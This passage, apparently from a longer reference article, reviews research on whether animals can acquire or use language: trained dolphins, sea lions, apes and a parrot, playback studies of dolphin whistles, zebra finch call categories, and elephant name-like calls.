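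Many of the test sentences were new to the dolphins. Herman's team gave Ake reversed pairs that she had never seen in one or both orders, and she carried out most of them correctly. They also combined structures that she had learned separately, such as "left, hoop, through" (swim through the hoop on your left) and instructions to take one thing to another. Without any training on the combination, she understood "right, hoop, frisbee, fetch" (take the frisbee to the hoop on your right) and "hoop, right, frisbee, fetch" (take the frisbee on your right to the hoop). She later did the same with five-sign sentences such as "right, basket, left, ball, in". When she was told "hoop, through" while the hoop lay flat on the bottom, she lifted it upright and swam through.

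The team also gave her sentences that broke the rules. Told to take the dolphin Phoenix to a stream of water, Ake stayed where she was and stared at the trainer. When a sentence had one object too many, as in "speaker, water, pipe, on", she usually picked out a part that made sense. In this case she put the pipe on the speaker, which required skipping the sign for water.

To find out whether the gestures stood for objects, the team asked the dolphin Ake about objects that might not be in the pool (Herman, 2010, *What Laboratory Research has Told Us about Dolphin Cognition*). They made the sign for an object followed by a "question" sign, and she pressed one paddle for yes if the object was there and another for no if it was not. With one object in the pool, she was right on 33 of 36 trials (92%) when the object they asked about was present and on 17 of 18 (94%) when it was absent. Always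 pressing "yes" would have scored 100% on the first set and zero on the second, so the two high scores together show that she was answering the question. With three objects in the pool, her scores fell to 72% and 78%.

### Syntax or learned rules

Ronald Schusterman, who had been training sea lions in a similar way, thought Herman was using the vocabulary of linguistics too soon. In Time's *Can Animals Think?* he complains that the language experiments "have moved too fast" and skipped simpler underlying abilities. His own early paper with Kathy Krieger was boldly titled *California Sea Lions Are Capable of Semantic Comprehension*. After two years of training, a female named Rocky knew 20 signs and obeyed 190 three-sign commands such as "black, ball, mouth".

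By 1992 Schusterman had a simpler account. Gisiner and Schusterman (1992), in *Combinatorial Relationships Learned by a Language-Trained Sea Lion*, describe a code that had grown to 23 signs and more than 7,000 possible instructions, far too many for Rocky to have learned one by one. They attribute her success to two abilities. She sorted signs into classes whose members were interchangeable, so she could immediately apply a pattern learned with four object signs to the others. She also learned conditional rules linking the classes, such as carrying the second object to the first if the last sign was "fetch".

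They tested this with 149 faulty sequences, mixed in with normal ones and never rewarded. In 51 of them, no object sign came directly before an action sign, and Rocky refused to act on 49 of those. When a sequence did contain such a pair, her response matched it on 50 of 67 trials. If two object signs preceded an action other than "fetch", she ignored the first object 11 times out of 12 and performed the action on the second. This fits her training, in which she learned "object, action" first and everything else as an addition to it.

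Rocky was also barely above chance at choosing where to take an object, a weakness that a total score would hide because she chose the right object to carry 95% to 100% of the time. She had to remember the destination while the other signs arrived. She seemed to have a talent for new words because she immediately paired an unfamiliar sign with the only unfamiliar object by exclusion, but a lasting link between the two formed only after tens or hundreds of rewarded trials.

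Similar rules could explain most of what Ake did. "Speaker, water, pipe, on" contains a legal sequence, and an animal with rules for legal sequences might pick it out. Herman replies that the dolphins used both the meanings of the signs and their order, as understanding a sentence requires. The two sides are closer than they sound, because a rule for carrying the second-named object to the first-named one is a rule of syntax, even if it took many food rewards to learn. Gisiner and Schusterman have a stronger point about words. A child who learns that "ball" refers to a ball can also say "ball" on seeing one, whereas Rocky's performance needed only a one-way link from sign to object. Ake's answers about absent objects are better evidence of reference than anything in Rocky's results.

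Whichever description is right, Ake handled instructions that nobody had taught her, which counts as intelligence under Legg and Hutter's definition. But this wasn't conversation, because nearly all the messages went from trainer to dolphin, and Ake replied only by obeying, refusing or pressing a paddle. Schusterman declined to call his animals' performance language, though he told the Los Angeles Times in 1990 that dolphins and seals might likewise not call what people do swimming.

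### Nim, Kanzi and Alex

Most ape projects tried to get the animal to produce language. In the 1970s the psychologist Herbert Terrace had a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, raised among people who used signs from American Sign Language. Nim learned more than a hundred signs and often strung them together, and for a while Terrace thought these strings were sentences. One of Nim's requests for an orange, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, begins "Give orange me give eat orange me eat orange". It has 16 signs but only five different ones, and the repetition adds no meaning. When Terrace studied films of the lessons, he found that Nim often copied signs his teacher had just made and that teachers were prompting him without realising it. This was another case of the Clever Hans effect, and Terrace concluded that Nim had not learned to make sentences.

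Kanzi, a bonobo who worked with the psychologist Sue Savage-Rumbaugh, picked up his first symbols as an infant by watching people try to teach them to his adoptive mother. He communicated by pressing symbols on a keyboard, usually one or two at a time and mostly to ask for things. He understood much more than he produced. Savage-Rumbaugh's team gave him hundreds of unusual spoken English requests and compared his responses with those of a two-year-old girl, who did about as well. Herman accepts that word order affected how Kanzi interpreted the requests.

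Alex, a grey parrot, could say his words aloud. Irene Pepperberg bought him in a pet shop in 1977 and taught him by letting him watch one person ask another about an object and hand it over when the other named it correctly. He learned labels for objects, colours, shapes and small numbers, and could say what was the same or different about two things. When asked what was different about two identical objects, he could answer "none".

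| Animal | What it produced | What it understood | How researchers controlled cueing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nim, chimpanzee | Over a hundred signs, in repetitive strings | The project concentrated on production | Poorly, as films later showed |
| Kanzi, bonobo | Keyboard symbols, mostly short requests | New spoken requests, about as well as a two-year-old | In blind trials the speaker was out of sight and others nearby could not hear the request |
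| Alex, grey parrot | Spoken labels and short phrases | Questions about colour, shape, material and number | A person who could not see the objects reported what he had said |
| Ake, dolphin | Yes and no, by paddle | Commands of up to five signs | Tests designed to exclude cues and observer bias |

Kanzi and Ake understood far more than they could express, so judging them by what they produced would have underrated them. The table also shows that their exchanges covered a narrow range. Kanzi's symbols were mostly requests, and the sentences given to Ake were commands or questions about what was in her pool.

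Alex came closest to conversation as this reference defines it, since he answered questions on several subjects and people acted on his requests. But an exchange with him usually ended after a question and an answer, or a request and its result, without either side building on what the other had just said. Whether that was enough to count as conversation depends partly on how strictly one defines the term, and a critic of step 2 of the argument from silence could reasonably start with Alex.

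The strongest evidence against apes' capacity for language comes from chimpanzees reared like children. Uhlíř (2018) argues that at least some aspects of language must be unique to humans, because these chimpanzees never acquire language. Children need only exposure to learn it, and the chimpanzees had plenty. Uhlíř adds that the same animals do impressive things in other areas of thinking, which is a reason to doubt that language measures intelligence in general.

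### Ben-Yami's case that no animal has acquired language

In Scientific American's *Can Animals Acquire Language?*, the philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami argues that no trained animal has matched a child in its third year. Children ask "why?" by the age of three, he writes, but no animal has asked anything. He takes this to show that animals don't want to know things and cannot justify what they do. Children also say "no" before they are two, and he argues that an animal without negation cannot grasp basic logic.

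His example is the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B". In a 2001 experiment, a person carried an object in a container behind three screens and then showed that the container was empty. Children aged four to six who had found nothing behind two screens tended to speed up on the way to the third, as if they knew the object had to be there. Dogs slowed down, as if each failed search had weakened their expectation of finding it.

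Ben-Yami then argues that following rules for the use of words takes negation. Words have right and wrong uses, and a speaker who realises that she has used one wrongly must understand that her use was *not* right. He concludes that animals cannot treat a sign as having a correct use, and that their apparent language is an association between a sign and what usually follows it.

The claim that no animal has said no is too strong. The dolphin Ake pressed the "no" paddle correctly for 17 of 18 absent objects, and the parrot Alex used the word to refuse things he didn't want. Ben-Yami could answer that refusing a toy or reporting that a hoop is missing falls short of negation, which can apply to any statement. That narrower claim holds up, since no animal has shown such a general use of "no".

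Ben-Yami's inference from missing words to missing thoughts is weaker. Varley's patients with aphasia could no longer build a clause but could still reason in steps, so an animal's failure to express negation doesn't establish that it can't reason with it. The timing in children also fits his inference poorly. They say "no" before they are two, but in Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey's four-cup test of this kind of reasoning, children of two and a half failed and only those of three and over succeeded. In 2019 Pepperberg's group reported that another grey parrot, Griffin, had passed a version of that test. One parrot is not much evidence, but it is the kind of evidence Ben-Yami thought was missing.

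There is no comparable evidence against his point about "why". According to one anecdote, Alex looked in a mirror and asked "what color?", but no animal has made a habit of asking people for explanations. Wild animals may want to know things, but they have not asked about them using the codes people taught them.

### Interfaces for wild dolphins

All these animals lived with people who controlled their food. Denise Herzing, who has studied Atlantic spotted dolphins in the Bahamas since 1985, wanted to try an exchange with wild ones, which could swim away. In the late 1990s her team used an underwater keyboard with them. Each key had a visual symbol and a matching artificial whistle, and stood for a toy or an activity the dolphins liked, such as playing with a scarf. While the dolphins watched, the swimmers used the keys with each other and handed over what each key stood for, much as Pepperberg's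 pairs of trainers had done for Alex. Herzing, Fabienne Delfour and Adam Pack published the results in 2012. Some dolphins, especially young females, were interested and joined in the games, but they did not start using the keyboard to ask for things.

A fixed keyboard is hard to use in open water, so Herzing worked with Thad Starner, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, on a wearable device for divers called CHAT. It plays an invented whistle for an object such as a piece of sargassum, a seaweed the dolphins play with. When it detects a copy of that whistle, the diver hears through headphones which object the dolphin may be naming. In 2013 the device detected a dolphin apparently making the sargassum whistle. That single detection could have been a false alarm, or the dolphin could have imitated the whistle without requesting anything. Ruling out these explanations would require dolphins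 to reliably use different whistles for different objects when they wanted those objects.

These devices require less of the dolphin than Lilly did, because the whistles suit its voice. But people invented the whistles, and the dolphins have little reason to learn them because they can already play with the swimmers without asking. Herzing has argued more generally for judging species on several separate scales. In *Profiling nonhuman intelligence* (2014), she had experts score dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines for brain complexity, signals, individuality, social life and openness to other species, so that skill with a humanlike language would not dominate the result.

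### What counted as a reply from Twain

In their 2021 encounter with the humpback Twain, McCowan and colleagues played a recorded "whup", the animal's own signal, and Twain called back. They counted a call as a reply, or "counter call", if it came after a playback and before Twain next surfaced or breathed.

They also checked whether she matched the rhythm of the playbacks. They compared the delay between her last call and the recording with the delay between the recording and her next call, and counted a match if the shorter delay was at least 41% of the sum of the two. For example, if the recording came 10 seconds after her last call, she matched it by answering roughly 7 to 14 seconds later. They estimated that a match was 9.9 times more likely while she seemed engaged than once she seemed agitated.

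Two steady rhythms can produce some matches by accident, particularly as the experimenters were timing their playbacks to her calls. Accidental matches could not easily explain why she called only during the playback period, so she was probably responding to the sound. It is much less clear what she took the sound to be. McCowan and colleagues say the recording may have been of her own voice. They could vary only the timing, and she may have lost interest in a partner that kept repeating itself. They had played 15 older recordings on other days, and none drew any interaction.

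McCowan called the encounter the first such exchange between people and humpbacks "in the humpback 'language'", according to the Safina Center's *“Conversing” With a Humpback Whale Named Twain*. Turn-taking with a single type of call doesn't support a claim that strong. Someone who repeated "hello" to a stranger for 20 minutes might also get replies and signs of agitation.

### What success would require

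The biologists Yossi Yovel and Oded Rechavi of Tel Aviv University proposed a standard in *AI and the Doctor Dolittle challenge* (2023), named after the fictional doctor who talks to animals. ScienceAlert lists the standard's three conditions.

1. People must use the animal's own signals, without teaching it new ones.
2. They must use them in several contexts, so that playing an alarm call to birds is not enough.
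3. The animal must respond measurably, "as if it were communicating with a conspecific", meaning a member of its own species.

Yovel and Rechavi's ban on teaching excludes most of the projects above. *Hacking animal communication with AI* (2023) explains that a trained response reflects what happened in the laboratory rather than how the animal naturally communicates. Their best example of partial success is a robotic honeybee that performs the waggle dance inside a hive, after which real bees fly to the place it indicates. The robot uses the bees' own signal and gets a natural response, but it can communicate about only one subject, so nobody can use it to ask a bee what it wants.

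| Attempt | The animal's own signals | Several contexts | Response as if to its own kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gestures to Ake | No | No | No |
| English with Alex | No | Partly | No |
| CHAT with spotted dolphins | No | No | No |
| Robot bee | Yes | No | Yes |
| Playback to Twain | Yes | No | Possibly |

Communicating in several contexts is the hardest condition to meet. One reason, Yovel and Rechavi think, is that animals communicate about only a few things, such as alarm and courtship. If so, people would have very little to talk about with a species, even with technology that let them say everything it can say. Yovel and Rechavi expect some of the obstacles to remain even if AI becomes a million times more powerful.

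The Coller-Dolittle prize, which Yovel chairs, is a competition based on these conditions. It awards $100,000 a year for research that is non-invasive, works in more than one context with the animal's own signals, and gets a measurable response. According to the Jeremy Coller Foundation's *Scientists win US$100,000 in 2026 Coller Dolittle prize* (2026), the grand prize, worth $500,000 in cash or a $10 million investment, requires the animal to communicate independently with the researchers without recognising that they are human.

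The annual prizes have gone to work on decoding dolphin whistles in 2025 and zebra finch calls in 2026. Yovel acknowledged in The Brussels Times' *Animals-humans* that the 2025 projects didn't really meet all the criteria. In June 2026 the prize's founder, Jeremy Coller, called genuine two-way communication "tantalizingly out of reach", though he was convinced someone would achieve it by 2030. As of December 2026 no species has met the standard. The committee also gave Pepperberg a lifetime award for her work with parrots, although the first condition would have disqualified that work.

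The grand prize requires that the animal not recognise its partner as human, which makes it a kind of Turing test with the roles reversed. Conversation does not require this, since two people can talk while each knows that the other is a foreigner. A dolphin that discussed fish, sharks and its relatives with a diver it knew to be human would not win the prize, but it would refute step 2 of the argument from silence.

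### What failure shows about the animal

When people fail to meet Yovel and Rechavi's standard, they are mostly the ones at fault, because they have to learn the animal's signals, reproduce them well and work out what they are for, while the animal only has to behave normally. McCowan and colleagues could not reproduce the lowest frequencies of the whup because their speaker cut out below 200 Hz. If a whale ignores a bad recording of a call played in the wrong situation, the whale is not at fault.

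Teaching projects require more of the animal, so their failures are better evidence about it, but only about the ability they tested. When the dolphin Peter failed to pronounce English, that was evidence about dolphins' vocal equipment. The chimpanzee Nim's failure to build sentences is evidence about chimpanzees' grammar, though his teachers prompted him and may have taught him that he could get food without using grammar.

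The earlier example with four conditions for conversation shows how much difference it can make to raise an ape among people. Suppose the chances of suitable signals, shared surroundings, a motive and a good enough effort are each 0.9 for such an ape. If it is highly intelligent, its chance of learning to converse is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If the probability that it is highly intelligent was 0.3 beforehand, failure to converse lowers that to about 0.13, compared with 0.28 for a wild species under the original figures. These numbers are also invented, and they still assume that any highly intelligent animal has a talent for language.

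The calculation also counts the failure to converse but leaves out the same projects' successes. Kanzi followed new spoken requests, Alex answered questions about colour and number, and Ake put the ball on her left into the basket on her right the first time anyone asked her to. None of them would have shown those abilities if people had judged their species by its failure to converse and never tried to teach them.

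## Recording and playing back the calls of dolphins and other animals

To study what animals' calls mean to each other, researchers record the calls, play them back and watch what the listeners do. Teaching animals a human code shows what they can learn from people, but little about the meaning of their own calls.

### How a playback experiment works

The first step is to record an animal whose identity the researchers know. This is hard with dolphins, because they make no consistent visible movement when they whistle. Researchers have followed a resident community of bottlenose dolphins in Sarasota Bay, Florida, since 1970. Sayigh (2026), in *How dolphins communicate*, describes how her team catches these dolphins and holds them briefly for health checks, attaches an underwater microphone to each one's forehead with a suction cup, and notes what is happening as it whistles. Some dolphins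 swim off wearing a tag that keeps recording their sounds and movements. The team's database holds nearly 1,000 sessions from 324 dolphins.

The second step is to sort the calls into types. Sayigh's team does this by eye from spectrograms, which plot a sound's pitch against time. Each whistle appears as a line with its own shape, or contour. During a health check, about 85% of a dolphin's whistles are its signature whistle. When a group swims freely and nobody knows which dolphin is whistling, researchers rely on repetition instead. *Assessing an acoustic bioindicator of leisure boating disturbance on bottlenose dolphins* gives one rule. A contour counts as a signature whistle if a recording contains at least four examples of it and 75% of them come within 1 to 10 seconds of another. Kriesell, Elwen and colleagues (2014), in *Identification and Characteristics of Signature Whistles in Wild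 Bottlenose Dolphins*, also used the timing of repeats to identify 28 signature whistles in 79 hours of recordings from a Namibian population of about 100.

The third step is to play the call through a speaker and, on other occasions, a control sound that lacks the feature under test. In *Bee Threat Elicits Alarm Call in African Elephants*, King, Soltis and colleagues (2010) played elephants the buzz of disturbed honeybees, with white noise (a steady hiss) as the control. The elephants retreated from the buzz, and shook their heads and dusted themselves more than they did for the hiss, so they were not simply reacting to a noisy speaker. They also gave a distinctive rumble. When the team played that rumble without the buzz, elephants shook their heads and retreated.

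Finally, researchers measure the response. They may count how often an animal turns towards the speaker, or time how long it takes to approach or call back. The Sarasota team films free-swimming dolphins from drones and records their replies.

### How playback misleads

Playback experiments with wild animals are slow, so researchers often test few subjects, which gives their studies the low statistical power common in animal cognition research.

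Reusing a recording causes a less obvious problem. If researchers play one recording of an alarm call to 20 animals and 18 flee, the animals may have fled from a click or some other oddity in that recording. The researchers have tested only one alarm call, so it would be a mistake to treat the trials as 20 independent tests of alarm calls. Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication, and researchers can avoid it by using recordings of several callers. The encounter with the humpback Twain had both faults, since the team played a single recording to a single whale.

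The Sarasota team found that how loud a playback was when it reached a dolphin also significantly affected how strongly the dolphin responded, so two whistles may seem to differ in meaning because one arrived louder.

Even a large and careful experiment may show only that animals can tell two sounds apart. Wild dolphins turn towards a speaker more often when it plays the whistle of a dolphin they know well than that of one they know less well. Researchers often conclude that the listener knows who is whistling. *Recognition of Frequency Modulated Whistle-Like Sounds by a Bottlenose Dolphin* raises the objection that the dolphin may only be responding to a familiar sound, as a person can look up at a familiar tune without knowing who wrote it.

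An animal's response to a recorded call is stronger evidence of the call's meaning when it fits one meaning better than others. Head-shaking may help an elephant avoid bee stings but would be no use against a lion, so an elephant that shakes its head at a rumble gives researchers more evidence of what the rumble means than one that only turns round.

### Signature whistles

In the 1960s Melba and David Caldwell found a way to record captive dolphins in isolation, and learned that each one mostly produced a single whistle of its own. Sayigh and her mentor Peter Tyack later found the same pattern in wild dolphins at Sarasota, and confirmed that the dolphins used these whistles while swimming undisturbed as well as while being held.

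Some researchers doubted that signature whistles exist, including Brenda McCowan, who later led the work with Twain, and Diana Reiss, who ran the mirror tests. The rival view, which *Whistle sharing in paired male bottlenose dolphins, Tursiops truncatus* summarises, was that isolated dolphins mostly make a simple rising whistle that they all share. Much of the dispute came from how each side sorted whistles into types, the second step of the method, which involves judgement. The dolphins' behaviour now favours signature whistles. According to *What's in a voice?*, dolphins can recognise an individual from the contour alone, after researchers have removed every trace of the caller's voice. The same team then played them non-signature whistles and found that they could not recognise a relative by voice when the contour was no help.

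A dolphin calf develops its signature whistle in its first few months, and several findings suggest that it does so by learning. *Vocal production learning in mammals revisited* reports that wild dolphins' signature whistles are more like those of their own population than like those of a captive colony, as if each calf had altered a whistle it heard. This evidence is weak because captive and wild dolphins also differ in other ways. Better evidence is that some captive dolphins' signature whistles seem to contain flat stretches resembling the whistles trainers blow.

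It is less clear whom calves learn from. *Acoustic Identity* reports that sons' whistles resemble their mothers', while daughters' whistles differ. It relates this to daughters staying in large nursery groups with their mothers, where others would need to tell the two apart. Sayigh reports only that some Sarasota calves have whistles like their mothers' while many do not, and treats the reasons as an open question. Once a dolphin has developed its whistle, the whistle changes little over its lifetime, especially in females. The whistles of males who form a lasting pair sometimes become more alike.

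In 2013 Stephanie King and Vincent Janik tested how wild dolphins respond to copies of their own signature whistles. The dolphins called back, but did not answer whistles that belonged to others. Richards reported the result in The Scientist as evidence that dolphins use and respond to individual names. It is good evidence that dolphins treat their own whistle specially. A more modest explanation is that hearing its own whistle's contour simply prompts a dolphin to produce it, but that would not explain why other dolphins make copies.

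King, Sayigh and colleagues (2013), in *Vocal copying of individually distinctive signature whistles in bottlenose dolphins*, found that copying occurred almost entirely between close associates, such as mothers and calves or allied males, while they were apart. The copies differed slightly from the originals, so a listener could tell a copy from the owner's own call. Dolphins seem to copy a whistle to get back in touch with its owner.

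Jason Bruck studied how long dolphins remember each other's whistles, using captive animals that aquariums had moved around for breeding. In results published in 2013, the dolphins responded differently to the whistles of former tank mates than to those of strangers, and Bruck concluded that this recognition can last at least 20 years. The study compared responses to familiar and unfamiliar sounds, so by itself it cannot show that a dolphin hearing an old companion's whistle thinks of that companion.

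Experiments in the wild have gone further by linking responses to the whistler's past behavior. *Cooperation-based concept formation in male bottlenose dolphins* (2021) concludes that males classify their allies by each one's signature whistle and record of cooperation. A 2026 study found that females responded more strongly to the whistles of males with a history of herding females, and NDTV reports that females ready to breed showed the strongest avoidance. In National Geographic's *How female dolphins know which males to avoid*, King offers two explanations. Females may be avoiding coercive males, or they may be avoiding males they have already mated with so that no male can be sure whether a calf is his. Either way, the female must connect the whistle with a particular male and his past, which requires much more than finding it familiar.

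### Whether a signature whistle is a name

Sayigh compares signature whistles to human names, and the comparison partly holds. *Name use by companion parrots* (2026) describes a human name as a learned label for one individual that several people in a group use, both to address that person and to talk about them when they are absent. It concludes that nobody has found unequivocal use of names by that standard in wild animals.

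Like a human name, a signature whistle is learned and belongs to one individual, and other dolphins use it to address that individual. But a dolphin mostly produces its own whistle, whereas people do not usually call out their own names, except in situations like the one Sayigh describes, where dolphins in murky water whistle to let others know where they are.

The more important difference is that people use names to talk about someone who is absent, which dolphins have not been shown to do with signature whistles. Sayigh's team has recordings in which a dolphin seems to copy the whistle of one that isn't there, but the team has not yet ruled out chance resemblance. If the copies are real, the dolphin might be referring to a third party, or it might be calling for a companion without noticing that it is out of earshot. Human names are useful chiefly because they can be combined with other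 words, as in "Anna has the fish." Nobody has shown a dolphin doing anything like that with a signature whistle, so "identity call that others can copy" is a more accurate description than "name."

### The shared whistles of Sarasota

Signature whistles identify the caller, so researchers would expect to find other messages in the remaining whistles. Sayigh writes that until recently her team thought these non-signature whistles were somewhat random. Jones, Daniels and colleagues (2020) had reported in *Five members of a mixed-sex group of bottlenose dolphins* that five US Navy dolphins shared one, but those animals had lived and worked together for at least 21 years and might have learned it from each other.

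In 2025, the Sarasota team published a much larger finding in a preprint, *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types*. In a community of 170 dolphins, they identified 22 non-signature whistle types that more than one animal used. They recorded one type, NSWA, from at least 25 dolphins and another, NSWB, from at least 35. The recordings come from free-swimming dolphins with tags as well as from health checks, which matters because dolphins being held might all make the same sounds from stress.

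Kemeny (2025), in *Do these Florida dolphins have a language?*, describes the discovery of NSWB. Around 2017 Sayigh noticed an odd whistle with a flat tone in the middle, and then heard another dolphin make it. The team once played the signature whistles of two closely bonded males to the pair as they swam together, and heard NSWB in return. They jokingly called it the "WTF" whistle, but they propose that it is a query dolphins make when they hear something unexpected.

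The team tested the two most common whistle types by playing them to free-swimming dolphins and comparing the responses with those to each dolphin's own signature whistle. The sample sizes below come from an earlier account of the same work, *First evidence for widespread sharing of stereotyped non-signature whistle types* (Sayigh, Janik and colleagues, 2024), so the 2025 totals may be larger.

| Whistle played | Trials | Response |
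|---|---|---|
| The dolphin's own signature whistle (control) | 21 | Approach in 76% of the trials where observers could see the response |
| NSWA, the possible alarm | 8 | Avoidance in all 6 trials where observers could see the response |
| NSWB, the possible query | 8 | Varied with the dolphin's age and sex |

In the control, most dolphins came towards the speaker when it played their own whistle, which shows that the speaker itself does not frighten them. NSWA had the opposite effect, but six trials are very few. Even with six avoidances out of six, the true rate could be as low as 54% at the 95% confidence level. Descriptions of the result have also become more cautious. The 2024 account reports that NSWA "consistently" drove dolphins away, the 2025 preprint that it did so in a majority of trials, and Sayigh's March 2026 article that it often did.

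A dolphin's own whistle is an unusually attractive sound, so it makes a poor neutral control. A better control would be another shared whistle, unrelated to danger and played at the same loudness. NSWB partly serves that purpose, because the dolphins' responses to it were mixed. Bruck, who was not involved in the work, told Kemeny that a dolphin might swim away from NSWA because the whistle was an alarm, because it was offensive or because it was too loud. Sayigh agrees that avoidance doesn't prove NSWA is an alarm but calls the idea a reasonable starting hypothesis. Recordings could also test it by showing whether dolphins produce NSWA when a shark or some other danger is near.

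The evidence that NSWB is a query is weaker. The team expected mixed responses because males might be keener than mothers with calves to explore something strange, but a whistle with no particular meaning would also get mixed responses. Better evidence is that dolphins made the whistle in response to playbacks in two trials. This fits Sayigh's 2026 description of the whistle as a possible expression of surprise. A query differs from an expression of surprise because someone who asks a question expects an answer. If NSWB is a query, dolphins that make it should wait for a reply, and others should tend to give one.

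The preprint also argues that the shared whistles are probably learned and probably refer to things, by analogy with signature whistles, which are learned and do refer to things. Researchers could test whether NSWA is learned by watching whether calves acquire it, or by checking whether dolphins elsewhere use a different whistle for the same purpose. The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum told Kemeny that the findings would be a very big discovery if they hold up, but that it is a big stretch to consider these whistles similar to words. Researchers are still adding to the catalogue and running playbacks.

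### Zebra finches that confuse calls with similar meanings

All these experiments use categories that people drew up, and dolphins may divide their whistles differently. Julie Elie, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Berkeley, sorted the calls of zebra finches, small Australian songbirds, into 11 types by sound and by what the birds were doing at the time. In *Categorical and semantic perception of the meaning of call types* (2025), Elie, de Witasse-Thezy and colleagues then tested whether the birds sorted the calls the same way.

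In *Zebra finches categorize their vocal calls by meaning*, Beckwith describes a task in which twelve finches had to pick out one type of call, which earned seeds, from ten other types, which earned nothing. Sanders explains that a finch heard hundreds of calls in random order, from a collection of about 8,000 by more than 30 birds, and could peck a button to skip any call. Using so many callers avoided the problem of reused recordings, because a finch could not succeed by memorising a few sounds. It had to recognise, say, a distance call whichever bird had made it. The finches did this with every type of call in the repertoire.

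Elie and colleagues found that, across the whole repertoire, finches confused calls used in similar situations more often than the sounds alone would predict. A finch uses a soft "tet" to keep track of companions nearby and a loud honk or "pitchiou", the distance call, to keep in touch with birds out of sight. The finches sometimes confused these two calls, which sound very different but serve much the same purpose. They seldom confused the tet with the "thuk" alarm call, although the two sound much alike.

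If the finches had been sorting calls by sound, they should have had the most trouble telling tet from thuk. Elie concludes that they have a mental representation of what the calls mean. One weakness is that the researchers judged similarity by acoustic measurements, which may miss differences that finches hear. Scientific American's *A scientist deciphered zebra finches' vocabulary* reports that the birds also confused aggressive calls with distress calls, which Elie's algorithm could not always separate by sound, so acoustic similarity may partly explain those errors. The contact calls are safer evidence because even people can hear that they are different.

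The finches may also understand less than the word "meaning" suggests. A finch might group the tet and the distance call because it has learned to expect a companion's reply after either one, without having any idea like "I am here". The category would still be based on how the calls are used. Frédéric Theunissen, the senior researcher on the study, told Sanders that he doesn't think zebra finches rank very high in intelligence, though he found their discrimination phenomenal. So calls can have meaning for an animal that isn't especially intelligent, and evidence of meaning in dolphins' whistles would not by itself show that dolphins are especially intelligent.

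Tests in which a caged finch pecks for seeds are useful because they cover a whole repertoire of calls at once. By contrast, *Challenges and new opportunities in deciphering the meaning of corvid call sequences* reports that after 65 years of research, playbacks have tested less than half of the chimpanzee's call types. But the finch repeats the task hundreds of times, and researchers can't ask a wild dolphin to do that.

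The bonobo Kanzi, who had learned keyboard symbols, offered a more direct test. *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls* (2025) reports an experiment in which he heard 96 bonobo calls, half of them alarm calls and half associated with food. After each call he chose among three symbols, so he had a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. He matched alarm calls to suitable symbols but did not do so for food calls. One animal with a very unusual upbringing can't represent his species, but his choice of symbol is more specific evidence of what a call brings to mind than a turn of the head.

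### Name-like calls in elephants

Elephants can imitate sounds, but they are not known to have signature calls for others to copy. The biologist Joyce Poole had noticed that when an elephant called to its family, sometimes many answered and sometimes only one. *African elephants address one another with individually specific name-like calls* (Pardo, Fristrup and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether the call itself identifies the elephant it is meant for. The study covered 469 rumbles by 101 elephants to 117 recipients in Kenya, according to *Elephants may call each other by name, a rare trait in nature* (Neme, 2024).

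They trained a random forest, a program that combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the acoustic features of most of the calls and used it to predict the recipients of the rest. It was right for 27.5% of calls, compared with an average of 8% when they shuffled the acoustic features so that they carried no information. It did best with rumbles to a distant companion (42%) or to a calf (47%), and very badly with greetings (4%), where the elephants are close together and a label would be less useful.

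Each elephant has a recognisable voice and tends to call to particular companions, so the program might have identified the recipient from the caller's voice. Pardo and colleagues therefore compared calls made by the same elephant, and found that its calls to one recipient were more alike than its calls to different recipients with whom it had the same type of relationship. They also tested whether callers were imitating the recipient. Of the 236 calls they could test, about 60% were less like the recipient's own calls than was typical for that caller, and the program still identified recipients from these calls better than chance.

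In the playback experiment, each of 17 elephants heard two calls from the same caller, one originally meant for it and one meant for another elephant. This is a good control because the voice and the relationship with the caller stay the same. On average, the elephants approached the speaker and called back sooner when the call had been meant for them, and they gave about 2.4 times as many calls. One elephant called eight times and went to the speaker after hearing the call meant for it, but called once and stayed put after the other.

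Kurt Hammerschmidt, a specialist in animal vocal communication at the German Primate Center, found no evidence of names in the study. He considers a good result in this field to be at least four to ten times better than chance, and this one is about 3.4 times better. He cites a study that assigned coo calls to individual females with 68.5% accuracy, when chance was about 1.5%. Matching a call to its maker is easier, though, because every animal has its own vocal tract, while a label for the listener may take up only part of a call and be missing from many. His point about the playback is stronger, because only 3 of the 17 elephants called more in response to the recordings meant for them, so a few animals that called often could account for much of the difference in the number of calls.

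He also argues that the results show imperfect imitation of the recipient, but 60% of the calls were less like the recipient's, which fits poorly with that explanation. Pardo and colleagues concede that settling the question would take a complete sample of each caller's sounds.

Yossi Yovel, who helped to write the standard for talking to animals, raised the most serious objection. He told Neme that more than one caller should use a name. Pardo and colleagues found that different elephants' calls to the same recipient were slightly more alike than their calls to different recipients. But when they tested the program on callers it had not been trained on, it was right for only 1.1% of calls, no better than chance. Yovel suggests that an elephant might habitually greet each companion differently, as a person might say "hi" to one friend and "hey" to another, and the program would mistake these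 greetings for names. The data, fewer than 500 calls, could not settle the matter because many pairs included a caller or a recipient that appeared in no other pair.

Some elephants probably recognise when a familiar companion's call is meant for them. Karl Berg, a biologist who studies parrots, told WFDD that the playbacks looked very convincing, but he was unsure whether to call the labels names or nicknames. A private nickname would be a smaller achievement than a name shared by the whole family.

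| Feature of human names | Dolphins' signature whistles | Elephants' rumbles |
|---|---|---|
| Others use it to address the individual | Yes, by copying | Probably |
| Different callers use the same one | Generally | Weak evidence |
| It need not imitate the individual's own sounds | No, the label is a copy | Probably |
| Others use it when the individual is absent | Unconfirmed | Unknown |

### How far meaning is from language

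Playback can show that listeners tell two calls apart, ignore irrelevant differences such as who is calling, and, in the best cases, respond in a way that suits one situation and not others. It is much less informative about callers. An elephant that rumbles at bees may intend to warn its family or may simply be frightened, and the listeners would benefit from leaving in either case. Recordings also can't adjust to the listener's reply, though James, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *Zebra finch females flexibly communicate with each other*, have begun to use AI models that can.

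The Sarasota preprint proposes that shared, context-specific whistles "could form the basis for a language-like communication system", which doesn't mean that dolphins have one. The 22 shared types, most of which have no known function, fall within the limit of about 25 messages that Beecher gives for other species, although each new calf adds a label, its signature whistle. Language also requires combining signals by rules. To find evidence that dolphins do this with whistles, researchers would have to play pairs of whistles in both orders and show that the order changes what dolphins do, as the order of a trainer's gestures did for Ake.

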